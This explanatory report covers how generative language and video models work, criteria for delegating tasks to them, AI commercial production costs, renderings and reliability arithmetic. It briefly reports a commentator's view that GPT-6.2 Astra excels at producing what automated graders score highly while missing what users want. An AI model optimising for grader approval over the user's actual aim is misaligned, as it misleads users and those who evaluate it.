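# What generative AI can be trusted to do, from commercial video to life-or-death military decisions

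## What generative models do and what it means to hand them a task

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on existing material of the same kind. A language model is a generative model that produces text; current ones also take images as input and operate other software. A video model produces moving pictures, often with sound, from a written description (the prompt), still images or other clips. Companies use video models to make commercials and architectural renderings. Armed forces use language models, alongside older kinds of software, to prepare military strikes.

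The leading models change every few months. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among language models in mid-November, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). For video, the company asks people to choose between two unlabelled clips that different models made from the same picture. The leaders in its *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* in autumn 2026 were MiniMax H3, FLUX 3 Max, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 and Wan 3.0, but the votes were too close to rank them. ByteDance plans to release Seedance 3.0 in late December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026).

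### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers train a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, on millions of token sequences until it can predict the next token from all the tokens before it. This core mechanism is relatively simple, as Goedecke notes in *Diffusion models explained simply*.

When a user sends a request, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The cycle repeats until the draw produces a token that marks the end of the answer. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

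p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, sets how strongly the draw favours high scores.

Suppose a request ends with "The capital of Australia is", and at T = 1 the network gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 7% and one other token 3%. About seven runs in a hundred will name Sydney. At T = 0.5 the formula squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises Canberra to 99.3% and lowers Sydney to 0.6%. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the top token. This makes the answers uniform but not necessarily correct, because if the network had scored Sydney highest, a temperature near zero would produce Sydney every time.

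Users cannot always turn the randomness down. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature and two related settings for Claude Fable 5.2. Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so a different word early in an answer can lead to a different argument and conclusion. Rewording a question or reordering the attached documents also shifts the probabilities.

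Current models usually generate long intermediate working before the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a wait of about 232 seconds before the first token of the answer, and an output speed of 103 tokens a second. If the working comes at the same speed, the model generates roughly 24,000 tokens during the wait. This working helps a great deal on hard problems, partly because the model can correct its earlier mistakes. The model still produces every token of the working by the same sort of draw.

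Which outputs are "probable" for a modern language model depends on more than the average internet text it learned to imitate. After the first round of training, developers reward outputs that graders (people or other software) score highly. This raises the probability of correct and useful answers, but also of whatever else the graders happen to favour. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misses what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an automated grader will rate highly. This is one user's opinion, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative.

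A true answer is therefore often the most probable one, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it. OpenAI's own figures give some idea of how often a model gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on another. One is a score on AA-AnalystAgent, a test by Artificial Analysis in which a model answers questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. It failed at least once on the other 37.5%, but it may have failed some of those every time, so its result changed between attempts on at most 37.5% of the questions.

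### How a video model turns noise into frames

Most video models work by removing noise. HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026), in *LTX-2*, describe one such model, from the company Lightricks, in enough detail to follow the whole process. The developers start with clips and detailed captions. An encoder compresses each clip into a much smaller array of numbers, because raw video is too large to work on directly. The training software then mixes random noise into the array, and the network learns to predict the way back. In the usual form of this method the mixture is

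x_s = (1 − s) · clip + s · noise

with s running from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise), and the network's task is to estimate the difference between noise and clip from the mixture and the caption alone.

To make a new video, the software runs the process in the other direction:

1. A language model converts the prompt into numbers, which the video network takes as an additional input.
2. The software fills the arrays for picture and sound with random noise.
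3. The network estimates which direction leads from this noise towards a clip that fits the prompt. The software moves the arrays a small step that way, and the network estimates again.
4. After a set number of steps the arrays hold a low-resolution version of the scene, at about half a megapixel per frame, with its composition and movement in place. A second program enlarges it, and the main network adds fine detail tile by tile.
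5. Decoders turn the arrays back into frames and sound.

All the frames of the clip take shape together, whereas a language model commits itself to one token before going on to the next.

The prompt steers the process through a technique that engineers call guidance. At each step the network makes its estimate with the prompt and again without it. The difference between the two estimates is the prompt's contribution, and the software enlarges it. LTX-2 does the same for sound, so that lips and voices match. For the picture, with x as the noisy video, c as the prompt, a as the sound and ∅ as a missing input, the formula is

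guided estimate = M(x, c, a) + 3 · [M(x, c, a) − M(x, ∅, a)] + 3 · [M(x, c, a) − M(x, c, ∅)]

The factors of 3 are settings that the developers chose. Higher values tie the result more closely to the prompt or the sound. The resulting clip is probable given the training material, but it follows the prompt more closely than it would if it were based on probability alone.

Different starting noise gives a different clip from the same prompt, so most users who dislike a result run the model again.

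The LTX-2 account applies fairly widely. *Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning* (2026) describes diffusion transformers that work on compressed video as the dominant design, and *Vorch-Human* (2026) lists 2024 and 2025 versions of HunyuanVideo, Wan and Seedance as examples. Companies that sell closed models publish less, so it is uncertain how far their newest products depart from this design.

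HaCohen and colleagues also list the model's limitations. In clips longer than about 20 seconds, the scene can drift and the sound can fall out of sync. With several speakers, the model sometimes gives a line to the wrong character. It has no explicit reasoning, and its factual accuracy depends on the text that a person or a language model supplies. Later products have extended the time limit, but a video model still has no separate step that checks whether the thing in the picture exists or works as shown.

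### Image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as truck, bus or rocket launcher. An object detector also draws a box around each object it labels. Developers train both on pictures that people have labelled. Neither produces new material or returns a label that isn't on its list. If the list has no entry for ambulances, the model will label an ambulance as something else or not label it at all.

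The users of a classifier choose a threshold, the score above which a label counts. Lowering it catches more of the real launchers but raises more false alarms. Both kinds of error are easy to count, because somebody can establish the right label for each test picture, but they are also easy to misread. If 100 of 100,000 vehicles are launchers, a detector that finds 99% of the launchers and mislabels 1% of the other vehicles will flag 99 launchers and 999 harmless vehicles. About ten of every eleven alarms are then false, although the detector is "99% accurate" on each type of vehicle.

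A language model's errors are harder to count, since any sentence in a summary can be wrong, and a summary can also mislead by leaving something out. The boundary between the two technologies is less clear now that language models accept images. A user can ask what a photograph shows, and the model generates an answer in text, without a fixed list of labels and usually without a score.

Military systems combine detectors with language models. A detector marks possible vehicles or buildings in aerial images, and a language model can then merge those marks with written reports into a summary for an officer. Unless the system's designers keep each label's confidence score attached, the officer may read a wrong label in a fluent paragraph without seeing that its score was low.

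### Four questions to ask of any task

Delegating a task to a model means letting its output take effect without a person redoing the work. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that besides dividing up work, delegation transfers authority and assigns responsibility for the outcome. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* finds that weekly requests per active business user to the company's large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November 2026. More requests don't necessarily mean more delegation, because a person who reads a draft closely and rewrites it has delegated very little.

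Whether delegation is sensible depends on the task at least as much as on the model, and four questions cover most of what matters:

1. How often is the output wrong?
2. How costly is it to check?
3. Can a mistake be undone, and who bears it?
4. Does the task require deciding what matters, or only producing something that a person can compare with a known aim?

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task. Those that correspond to these questions are uncertainty about success, verifiability, reversibility, criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are) and subjectivity. The list is part of a proposed framework, not a finding, and they wrote it mainly for software agents that pass work to one another. "Subjectivity" fits the last question poorly. Their example is designing a compelling logo, where success is a matter of preference. Whether an attack would kill too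 many civilians is not a matter of preference in that sense, though no measurement settles it either.

Current models can produce a 30-second commercial in a single run. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) claims that Seedance 2.5 can generate 30 seconds of video with sound from a prompt and up to 30 reference images. The results are often unsatisfactory. RightsTech's *How do AI models generate videos?* (2025) calls the output "hit or miss" for casual users, who typically need "another pass or 10". The models have improved since then, but a client still can't accept the first take without checking it. In a University of Hong Kong comparison of more than ten models, which Inc. Russia reported in 2026, the best model, Seedance 2.0 Pro, scored 3.84 out of 5 for video quality.

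Frequent failure does little harm here, because checking is quick and discarded takes cost little. A take lasts half a minute, and checking the product, the lettering and the faces carefully takes a few minutes more. A discarded take costs between about $1.30 and $17 at the prices that Artificial Analysis lists for FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5. Until the commercial airs, the advertiser can throw everything away at its own expense. Broadcasting it adds some risk for other people, because a false claim about the product can mislead buyers, and showing a stranger's likeness without consent can injure that person. The client has set the aim in advance and can choose between takes by watching them and deciding which it prefers.

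Approving an air strike means deciding that an attack on a particular place may go ahead at a particular time. There is no general error rate for this task. The rate will vary with the type of target, the region and the age of the information. A good result on test images is weak evidence that a model will be right about a building that has changed hands since the last photograph. Nobody may learn afterwards whether the approval was right, so there is often no usable record of errors.

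Checking is also slow. It requires recent images, independent sources and people who know the place, and the time pressure that makes a fast summary attractive also leaves no time to verify it. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models are prone to overconfidence when they are factually wrong, so a confident tone doesn't help in deciding what to check. They add that for high-consequence tasks, a human may be cheaper once the cost of rigorous monitoring is included.

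Nobody can undo a strike. If it was a mistake, the people at the site suffer the harm, though they had no part in the decision. The officer who approved the strike and the state may face an inquiry or pay compensation, but neither can take on the loss in their place.

Some of the work behind an approval has a known aim, such as establishing whether a building is a barracks or a school. That is a question of fact, so a model's answer is right or wrong. The answer matters for distinction, the rule of war that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives. Another rule, proportionality, forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Even with every fact established, somebody has to decide how many civilian deaths a given advantage could justify. Tomašev and colleagues write that fully autonomous agents would need to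 be trusted with moral decisions, and that contemporary agents are "severely lacking" in that capacity. The studies they cite for this date from 2020 to 2023, before any of the current models, so the claim needs newer evidence. Even with better models, proportionality decisions could remain hard to check, because there is no correct answer to compare them with and the person checking must weigh the case again.

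## Making commercials and renderings with generative models

Advertising is one of the lower-stakes uses of generative models, and people who make commercials with them have described their methods in some detail. The video model replaces the shoot, including the crew, the location, the sets and often the actors. People still decide what the commercial is about, choose among the takes, edit them and approve the result. Architects and product designers use similar models for renderings, which are pictures of things that nobody has built or photographed yet. Some renderings have to be exact, and a model that makes good commercials can be unsuitable for those.

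### From script to finished film

Directors often compete for a job before there is a script, using a treatment, a document that shows the client how the film would look. In *AI Commercial Production*, Dressen (2026) writes that generative AI has changed this stage of his work as a director more than any other. Directors traditionally build a treatment from other people's films, and the client has to imagine how the proposed film would differ. A generated picture can show the proposed setting and lighting directly.

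A language model can supply ideas and wording for a script while a person chooses among them. NPR's *An AI video ad is making a splash* (2025) describes how P.J. Accetturo, an advertising veteran, made a 30-second commercial for Kalshi for the 2025 NBA Finals. Kalshi, a company that lets people bet on the outcome of events, gave him themes, ideas and bits of dialogue. He asked Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT for more ideas, picked the best and shaped them into a script. The four-person agency OK Future relied less on models at this stage when it made a commercial for Goodwipes, a personal hygiene brand, that spoofed one of OpenAI's. According to Digiday's *Inside agency OK Future's AI 'pressure cooker' experiment with Goodwipes*, the agency and the client handled the script, characters, storyboards and edit, and used models for the pictures and voices.

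The team next decides what the characters, product and setting will look like, usually by making still images. The Dor Brothers, a Berlin video studio, ask chatbots for image prompts and use image models to turn them into pictures. They then refine the prompts and pass them to a video model, according to *AI Video Goes Mainstream*. Trying out a look is cheaper in stills than in video. Google charges about seven cents for an image of roughly a megapixel and about ten cents for each second of video from Gemini Omni Flash.

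A still can also control the video directly. Ozuysal's *How to access Seedance 2.5 on fal*, a guide from a company that rents out access to models, describes two ways to do this. The user can supply one image as the first frame of a clip and another as the last, or attach reference images along with up to 10 clips and 10 sound files and refer to each by its label in the prompt. Real photographs of the product are safer references than generated ones, since a generated picture of a bottle may already have the wrong label.

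Generating video of real people takes more preparation, because a team has to obtain each person's consent and check the seller's rules. Chime, an American financial company, built a national television commercial from photographs of nearly 100 of its customers, according to gen-ai.news' *How Chime Used Runway to Produce Their Latest National TV Spot* (2026). But *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that ByteDance's editing app CapCut blocked input images with real faces or copyrighted characters when it offered Seedance 2.0, and fal may require a separate approval for faces.

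The next step is to write a prompt for each shot. Accetturo has Gemini or ChatGPT convert the script into shot descriptions, at most five at a time because he finds that the quality drops with longer batches. He repeats the full scene description in every prompt because the video model generates each clip separately and has no access to the previous one unless the user attaches it. A usable prompt reads like instructions to a film crew. Ozuysal's examples specify the lens, the camera's position and movement, the light, the order of events, any dialogue and the background sounds.

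The team then generates many cheap drafts. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* recommends making three or four at 360p (360 pixels high), changing one thing each time. A test in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash*, by the reseller Segmind, contradicts this advice. The 360p draft was a different take from the 720p version, and the two differed more as the clip went on. The 720p version matched the 1080p and 4K versions, probably because the higher resolutions are enlargements of the same clip, while the 360p draft is generated from different random noise. Segmind recommends drafting at 720p and using 360p only to check whether the model follows the prompt at all.

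Seedance 2.5 has a draft mode that returns a 480p preview with an identification number. The user can turn that draft into a 1080p or 4K clip within 14 days.

People still select clips by eye, and this takes up much of the work. In 2025, Accetturo needed 300 to 400 generations with Google's Veo 3 to get 15 usable clips, though newer models probably need fewer. Software can take over some of the coordination around this step. Ozuysal asked fal's agent, a language model that operates the other tools, for a six-shot teaser for a pair of glasses. The agent wrote a plan, generated a still for each shot and waited for his approval before it spent money on video. He could reject a still or send it back with comments.

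Editing has changed little. Accetturo arranged the clips in ordinary editing software and added music. If a hand becomes distorted halfway through a four-second clip, an editor can use only the first two seconds. Text that must be correct, such as the brand name, price or legal notice, is best added during editing with normal graphics tools.

Users of Seedance 2.5 put a line of dialogue in quotation marks, and the character speaks it with matching lip movements. But each clip has its own background noise, so the sound can change abruptly at every cut. Editors usually cover the cuts with music or one continuous recording of background sound.

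Generative models help least with legal and brand approval, which comes last. Somebody has to confirm that the product does what the film shows, that the people in it have agreed to appear, and that the company has the rights to the music. Goodwipes' marketing department told Digiday that it was still working out its legal approvals and how comfortable its own staff were with AI.

Lindsay Brillson, head of brand at the video-AI company Pika, suggests more practical checks in Tom's Guide's *Why AI ads make consumers question product quality, according to an expert*. The product's label, colour and proportions should be the same in every frame. At least five people should watch the film without any explanation, to find out whether they react to the idea or to how it was made. Someone should also look for the frame that would be most embarrassing as a screenshot. These checks cost little compared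 with a shoot, but they require a person with the authority to stop the film.

### What a 30-second spot costs

Sellers of Seedance 2.5 charge by the token, which here means a unit of video and not of text. Ozuysal gives the formula:

tokens = width × height × seconds × 24 / 1,024

The 24 is the number of frames per second. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p one, so a second of 1080p video uses 2.25 times as many tokens. The length of the prompt doesn't affect the token count.

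A token can cost about twice as much from one seller as from another. CometAPI's *Seedance 2.5 API pricing* gives the official rate of BytePlus, ByteDance's own cloud service, which works out to $0.231 a second for 720p. fal charges about twice that for a version hosted in the United States. For 1080p, the rate in Segmind's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing* works out to about $0.60 a second, roughly half of fal's. Pika's *Seedance 2.5* offered 1080p at 24% off, or about $0.45 a second, until mid-September 2026.

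| Model and seller | Resolution | Price per second | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash, Google | 720p | $0.10 | $3 |
| Wan 3.0, CometAPI | 1080p | $0.20 | $6 |
| Seedance 2.5, BytePlus rate in CometAPI | 720p | $0.231 | $7 |
| Seedance 2.5, Segmind | 1080p | $0.60 | $18 |
| Seedance 2.5, fal | 480p | $0.2205 | $7 |
| Seedance 2.5, fal | 1080p | $1.164 | $35 |
| Seedance 2.5, fal | 4K | $1.84 | $55 |

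These prices are from August to November 2026. The older Seedance 2.0 cost about $0.14 a second on ByteDance's Chinese cloud service in March, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026).

What matters for a budget is the price of a clip that the team accepts. If g is the price of generating a take, r the cost of the time someone spends reviewing it, and q the share of takes that pass, then

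cost per accepted clip = (g + r) / q

CometAPI calculates the cost of an accepted clip without counting review. A five-second clip at 720p costs about $1.16, so if 70 out of 100 pass, each accepted clip costs $1.65. If a reviewer paid $75 an hour spends two minutes on each take, that adds $2.50 per take and raises the cost of an accepted clip to about $5.20. At Accetturo's rate of about one usable clip in 25, each accepted clip would cost more than $90, with over two-thirds of that going to the reviewer's time.

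The same formula shows why teams build a commercial from short shots even though the model can generate 30 seconds in one run. Suppose each five-second stretch independently has a 70% chance of being free of visible faults. The chance that all six stretches in a 30-second take are clean is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The team would need eight or nine takes on average at $6.93 each, about $59 in total, while generating six clean clips separately would cost about $10. The independence assumption is crude, though, and characters and lighting are more likely to stay the same throughout a single long take.

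A full budget might look like this. It assumes 15 shots, four-second takes (the shortest Seedance 2.5 allows) and, for each shot, 25 drafts at 480p and two finished versions at 1080p. The generation prices are fal's and Google's. The hours and wages are assumptions for illustration.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference images | 100 × $0.067 | $7 |
| Drafts at 480p | 1,500 seconds × $0.2205 | $331 |
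| Finished versions at 1080p | 120 seconds × $1.164 | $140 |
| Reviewing 405 takes | 13.5 hours × $75 | $1,013 |
| Script, prompts, editing, sound | 100 hours × $75 | $7,500 |
| Legal and brand review | 8 hours × $300 | $2,400 |
| Total | | about $11,400 |

Generation accounts for about 4% of the total. If the model improved enough that each shot took only ten drafts, the team would save only about $760. Skipping the cheap drafts and generating all 375 takes at 1080p would raise the cost of the video from $471 to about $1,750. The budget leaves out the agency's profit and the price of showing the commercial, which for a large sports event can be far more than the total.

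Advertisers have reported large savings, though each of the published figures leaves something out.

| Advertiser | Time | Published figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi (2025) | Two days | Under $2,000 for prompting the models | Accetturo's fee |
| Goodwipes | Four days | $700,000 projected for production | The actual cost |
| Chime | Not given | $200,000 saved on one clip | The cost of the whole commercial |

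Kalshi's $2,000 figure is plausible, since 300 to 400 short clips at 1080p would cost about that much even at fal's current prices. The figure covers generation but not Accetturo's pay, which Kalshi declined to disclose. Accetturo himself wrote that the low cost doesn't mean anyone can do it.

Digiday reports that the models reduced Goodwipes' projected production cost of $700,000, but the company hasn't calculated how much it saved. Its head of marketing estimated only that the spot cost less than a location scout, production team, director and post-production editing would have. The agency's founder, Frank Cartagena, said that a one-minute commercial normally takes about six weeks. His team finished in four days by working in shifts around the clock to catch the attention that OpenAI's commercial was getting, and one member threatened to quit at two in the morning. Cartagena called the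 pace unsustainable and did not recommend it as the norm.

Chime's $200,000 figure comes from a customer story on the website of Runway, which sold Chime the software. gen-ai.news summarises the story without independently checking it. The figure may be right, but Runway had a strong incentive to choose its most impressive customer and that customer's most expensive clip.

A more general problem with savings of this kind is that they compare a real film with one that nobody made. A small brand that would never have spent $700,000 on a social-media joke doesn't save $700,000 by making one for a few thousand. The saving is real for a company that regularly films commercials, but some costs remain whatever technique it uses, such as the cost of getting permission from a famous person or a film studio. Kalshi's *Grease*-inspired commercial for the 2026 NBA Finals starred the basketball player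 Giannis Antetokounmpo and his brothers. *Kalshi Debuted Its Giannis Antetokounmpo NBA Finals Ad* (Harrie, 2026) reports that the company secured the rights from Paramount and finished production in just under 30 days.

### Lettering, continuity and physics

Wrong lettering is the easiest fault to see. A sign shows something that is almost a word, or the spelling on a label changes halfway through a clip. Video models work on a compressed picture that uses very few numbers to represent small letters, and nothing in the process checks the spelling. An error too small to matter in a leaf can change a word. OK Future had trouble editing text in the Goodwipes spot, even with 2026 models.

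Changes between shots are harder to notice because each clip looks fine on its own. A jacket usually keeps its colour within a clip, but for the next clip the model makes up new details wherever the prompt and reference images leave them open. The jacket may gain a pocket, or the sun may move to the other side of the street. Brillson says garbled words and distorted hands are becoming rare, and small shifts in lighting and wardrobe are now among the things that make a film look generated. A reviewer has to compare the shots side by side to find these shifts. If the product has a 95% chance of looking right in each of 15 shots, it would look right in all 15 only 46% of the time.

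Generated video gets physics wrong where things touch, pour, break or carry weight. A glass may fill without the jug emptying, or a foot may slide over the ground. The model does best on movements that are common in its training material, because it doesn't calculate forces or track how much liquid is left.

Researchers have several ways to test whether generated video obeys the laws of physics. *PVBench* (2026) uses physical measurements of individual objects, whereas *PhyMetric* (2026) uses questions about the whole scene. As an example of measurement, software can track a dropped ball and compare its fall with the expected distance, about 1.2 metres in the first half second (12 frames at normal film speed). Questions are better suited to faults that have no simple formula, such as a cup passing through a table.

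In *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance scored its own model and several competitors on physics and on-screen text. Higher scores are better. "Physical feedback" and "physical phenomena" are the report's own categories.

| Model | Physical feedback | Physical phenomena | Text overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 3.62 | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| Kling 3.0 | 3.23 | 2.77 | 2.00 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.91 |
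| Veo 3.1 | 2.75 | 2.33 | 2.17 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 2.46 | 1.92 | 2.15 |

The company that ran this test also made the winning model, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. The differences between each model's scores are more informative. Kling 3.0 came second on physical feedback and last on text overlay, so a team could reasonably choose it for a shot of a running horse and avoid it for a shop window. Seedance improved greatly from 1.5 to 2.0, and 2.5 has since replaced 2.0, so these scores probably understate what the best current models can do.

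*Sci-VBench* (2026) is a broader test on a more difficult subject, scenes from science that require knowledge and reasoning. It compares 16 models, eight commercial and eight open-source. On a subset of 150 examples, each model received two sets of four scores. Gemini Omni Flash averaged 3.38 in the first set and 3.18 in the second, compared with Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.1 (3.15 and 3.06), Seedance 2.0 (3.14 and 2.94) and the older Sora 2 (2.98 and 2.68). The order is the same in both sets. Individual scores varied widely, from 2.53 to 4.12 for Gemini Omni Flash.

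How much wrong physics matters in a commercial depends on what the footage is supposed to prove. Commercials rarely need a correct chemical reaction, so a middling result on science scenes matters little for selling shoes. Kalshi's commercial showed a farmer in a pool full of eggs, and a viewer who noticed an impossible splash would have taken it as part of the joke. But in a commercial for a stain remover, the way the stain disappears is the advertiser's claim about the product, and a generated demonstration is no evidence that the product works, even if the physics looks perfect.

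### Computed and generated renderings

Architects had been making realistic pictures of unbuilt houses for decades before generative models existed. They use rendering programs, which compute an image from an exact description of the scene. The description contains the coordinates of every wall, window and step, together with the materials, the lights and the position of the camera. For each pixel, a typical program does the following:

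1. It sends a ray from the camera through the pixel and finds the first surface that the ray meets.
2. It looks up the material of that surface, which determines how much light it reflects in each direction.
3. It follows more rays from that point towards lamps, the sky and other surfaces, to find out how much light arrives there.
4. It repeats this for many random paths and averages the results.

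The program is estimating the quantity

L_out = L_emit + ∫ f · L_in · cos θ dω

L_out is the light that leaves the surface towards the camera, and L_emit is the light that the surface itself emits. L_in is the light arriving from a particular direction, f is the share of it that the material reflects towards the camera, and θ is the angle between that direction and the perpendicular to the surface. The integral adds up the reflected light from all directions. Because the paths are random, the image is grainy at first. Using four times as many paths halves the grain, and with enough paths the image converges on the single correct image for that description of the scene.

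A generative model produces a different, equally probable picture each time it runs on the same prompt and sketch, so more computing doesn't bring the picture closer to a particular building.

The difference is clearest with dimensions. In a computed image, an object of width X at distance Z from the camera has a width in pixels of

x = k · X / Z

where k depends on the lens. If k is 1,000, a window 1.2 metres wide at a distance of ten metres takes up 120 pixels. When the architect widens it to 1.5 metres, it takes up 150 pixels, and nothing else in the building moves. A sketch or photograph contains only the 120 pixels. A window 1.8 metres wide at a distance of 15 metres would look exactly the same size, so the picture alone cannot settle which of the two it is. The generative model fills the gap with whatever is usual for such windows, and the result looks convincing for the same reason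 that it may be wrong.

Materials are also hard to control through a prompt. A rendering program can store oak as measured values of colour and reflection, which the user can apply to one floor without changing the rest of the room. Putting the word "oak" in a prompt shifts the whole picture towards images with oak in them. The grain may change from one view of the room to the next, and a request for a darker floor may also darken the walls.

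None of this matters for a mood image. Early in a project, the architect hasn't decided the dimensions, and the client is choosing between a bright courtyard and a dark wooden hall. Pictures generated from a rough sketch can help the client choose in an afternoon, and the architect will correct a mistake in the width of the stairs in the next round of drawings. It does matter when other people rely on the picture, such as neighbours who want to know whether a new block will overshadow their garden, a buyer who is paying for a flat before construction, or a joiner who has to build what the client approved.

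Users can narrow the gap by giving the generative model a computed line drawing or a map of distances along with the prompt. This keeps most edges in place, but the model still may not follow the extra input exactly. Checking the result requires laying the outlines of an exact digital model of the building over the picture. Once that model exists, computing the image from it takes little extra work. A sensible compromise is to compute the building and generate only the sky, the trees and the passers-by.

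An app from Google falls in between. It turns photos of a home into a video tour of its rooms. The company says the app shows the home in an "aspirational state" at the best time of day and adds no furniture or details that don't exist. A buyer can't easily judge whether the app always does this, because the model has to fill in any corner that the camera shows but no photo covers.

Product pictures can fail in the same way. Brillson recalls that when she was shopping for a child's car seat, the pictures of a well-regarded one included an AI-generated baby of the wrong size. She and her husband bought a different seat. Parents use such pictures to judge whether a child will fit, though the baby was presumably added as decoration.

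Video games combine the two methods in what is called neural rendering. The game computes a low-resolution image from exact geometry, and a neural network enlarges it. If the network enlarges a 1080p image to 4K, the game has computed only a quarter of the pixels. Systems such as Nvidia's DLSS can also generate whole frames between the computed ones. With three generated frames for each computed one, the game computes only one in 16 of the pixels displayed.

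This is safe because the network affects only the picture. The game still uses the exact geometry to decide whether a ball crossed the line, and any smeared edge disappears in a fraction of a second. Some newer research systems generate the game itself in response to the player's actions. *PVBench* counts them among the video generators that researchers treat as models of a world. These systems have no exact layout behind the picture, so a room may have changed when the player comes back to it.

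### How audiences respond

Advertisers are adopting generative models faster than audiences are coming to like the results. Tom's Guide reports that 83% of advertising executives surveyed by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an American trade association, said their company used AI in the creative process, up from 60% in 2024. Only 45% of Generation Z and millennials had a positive opinion of AI-generated advertising. A survey by WARC and TikTok found that at least 73% of marketers used generative AI for images or video, according to Digiday.

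The consumer figure is close to that of an August 2024 study. Debra Aho Williamson, a marketing analyst who worked on that study, told NPR that 48% of the young consumers in it felt positive about AI-generated commercials. The three-point difference is too small to show a decline, particularly if the two surveys asked different people or worded the question differently. But the similar results do suggest that two years of rapid technical progress haven't made the idea more popular.

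Surveys of this kind measure attitudes to the label "AI ads". Respondents probably think of the ads they recognised as AI-made, which tend to be the bad ones, and may have seen good ones without noticing. AI commercials could therefore still be effective despite a low score, though the score does imply a risk for any brand that becomes known for using AI.

Coca-Cola is the best-known example of that risk. It released Christmas films with AI-generated visuals in 2024 and again in 2025, and viewers criticised both. Brillson points out that nobody outside the company knows how the films affected sales. Coca-Cola's decision to use AI again suggests that the first release did no serious damage, but the company may have had other reasons, such as lower costs or a wish to learn the technique.

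The successes are no easier to interpret. Goodwipes' spoof reached more than 750,000 views on Reddit in 48 hours and later almost 1.5 million, with little criticism of its use of AI. Kalshi's commercial had more than three million views on X within a week. These figures don't show whether anyone bought anything. Williamson needed several viewings to work out what Kalshi was advertising. She thought a version with human actors could have had the same energy, and that much of the attention came from the use of AI. If she is right, some of that attention will fade as such commercials become common.

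A field experiment could separate these explanations. The advertiser would make a filmed and a generated version of the same script, show each to a randomly chosen group and compare clicks or purchases. The groups have to be large, because few people click. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 16 · p · (1 − p) / d²

where p is the usual click rate and d the difference that the advertiser wants to be able to detect. With a click rate of 1% and a difference of a tenth of that, each group needs about 158,000 people. The random assignment also has to be real. Advertising platforms normally show each version to the users they predict will respond to it, so an ordinary comparison of two campaigns partly measures who saw them.

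One answer advertisers give to the criticism is that cheap production makes testing affordable. Williamson expects brands to try several concepts on small groups and drop those that fail. Alok Saboo, a professor of marketing at Georgia State University, expects different versions for different places and audiences. Goodwipes' head of marketing told Digiday that the spoof would have been worth the risk even if nobody had watched it, because her team learned how to make one.

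Brillson replies that people are blaming the tool for careless work. She thinks viewers will go back to judging the idea once the visible faults are gone, and that brands should spend their savings on better creative staff. She works for a company that sells video models, so she has an interest in this view, but she also says that most of the generated advertising she sees today would not be good enough on its own.

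Saboo argues that AI makes video campaigns possible for small brands that could never afford a traditional one, but Brillson thinks small brands have the most to lose. People already know what is in a can of Coca-Cola, so a bad commercial doesn't make them doubt the drink. A new brand's commercial may be the first thing a customer learns about it, and if it looks careless, the customer may wonder what else the company was careless about. She thinks the risk is greatest for products that people eat, swallow or put on their bodies.

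## Measuring whether a model is reliable enough for a task

A success rate that is high enough for one task can be far too low for another, depending on whether someone checks the output before it is used. The director of a commercial can throw away bad takes, so a video model is useful even if it usually fails. If an insurer lets a language model settle a thousand claims without anyone checking its decisions, every wrong one reaches a customer.

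### One good output or every output right

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one good output = 1 − (1 − p)^n

chance that every output is right = p^n

If each video take has a 20% chance of being usable, twenty takes will include at least one usable take 98.8% of the time. If each decision has a 99.5% chance of being correct, a thousand decisions will all be correct only 0.7% of the time and will contain five errors on average.

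| Success rate per attempt | At least one of 20 good | All 20 right | All 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.8% | almost never | almost never |
| 90% | almost always | 12% | almost never |
| 99.5% | almost always | 90% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | almost always | 99.8% | 90% |

For a 99% chance of no errors in 1,000 decisions, the insurer would need a model that makes about one error in 100,000.

The formula for getting one good output also assumes that somebody can recognise it, as a director can with video takes. Twenty different answers to a tax question are much less useful to someone who can't tell which is right.

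### When errors come together

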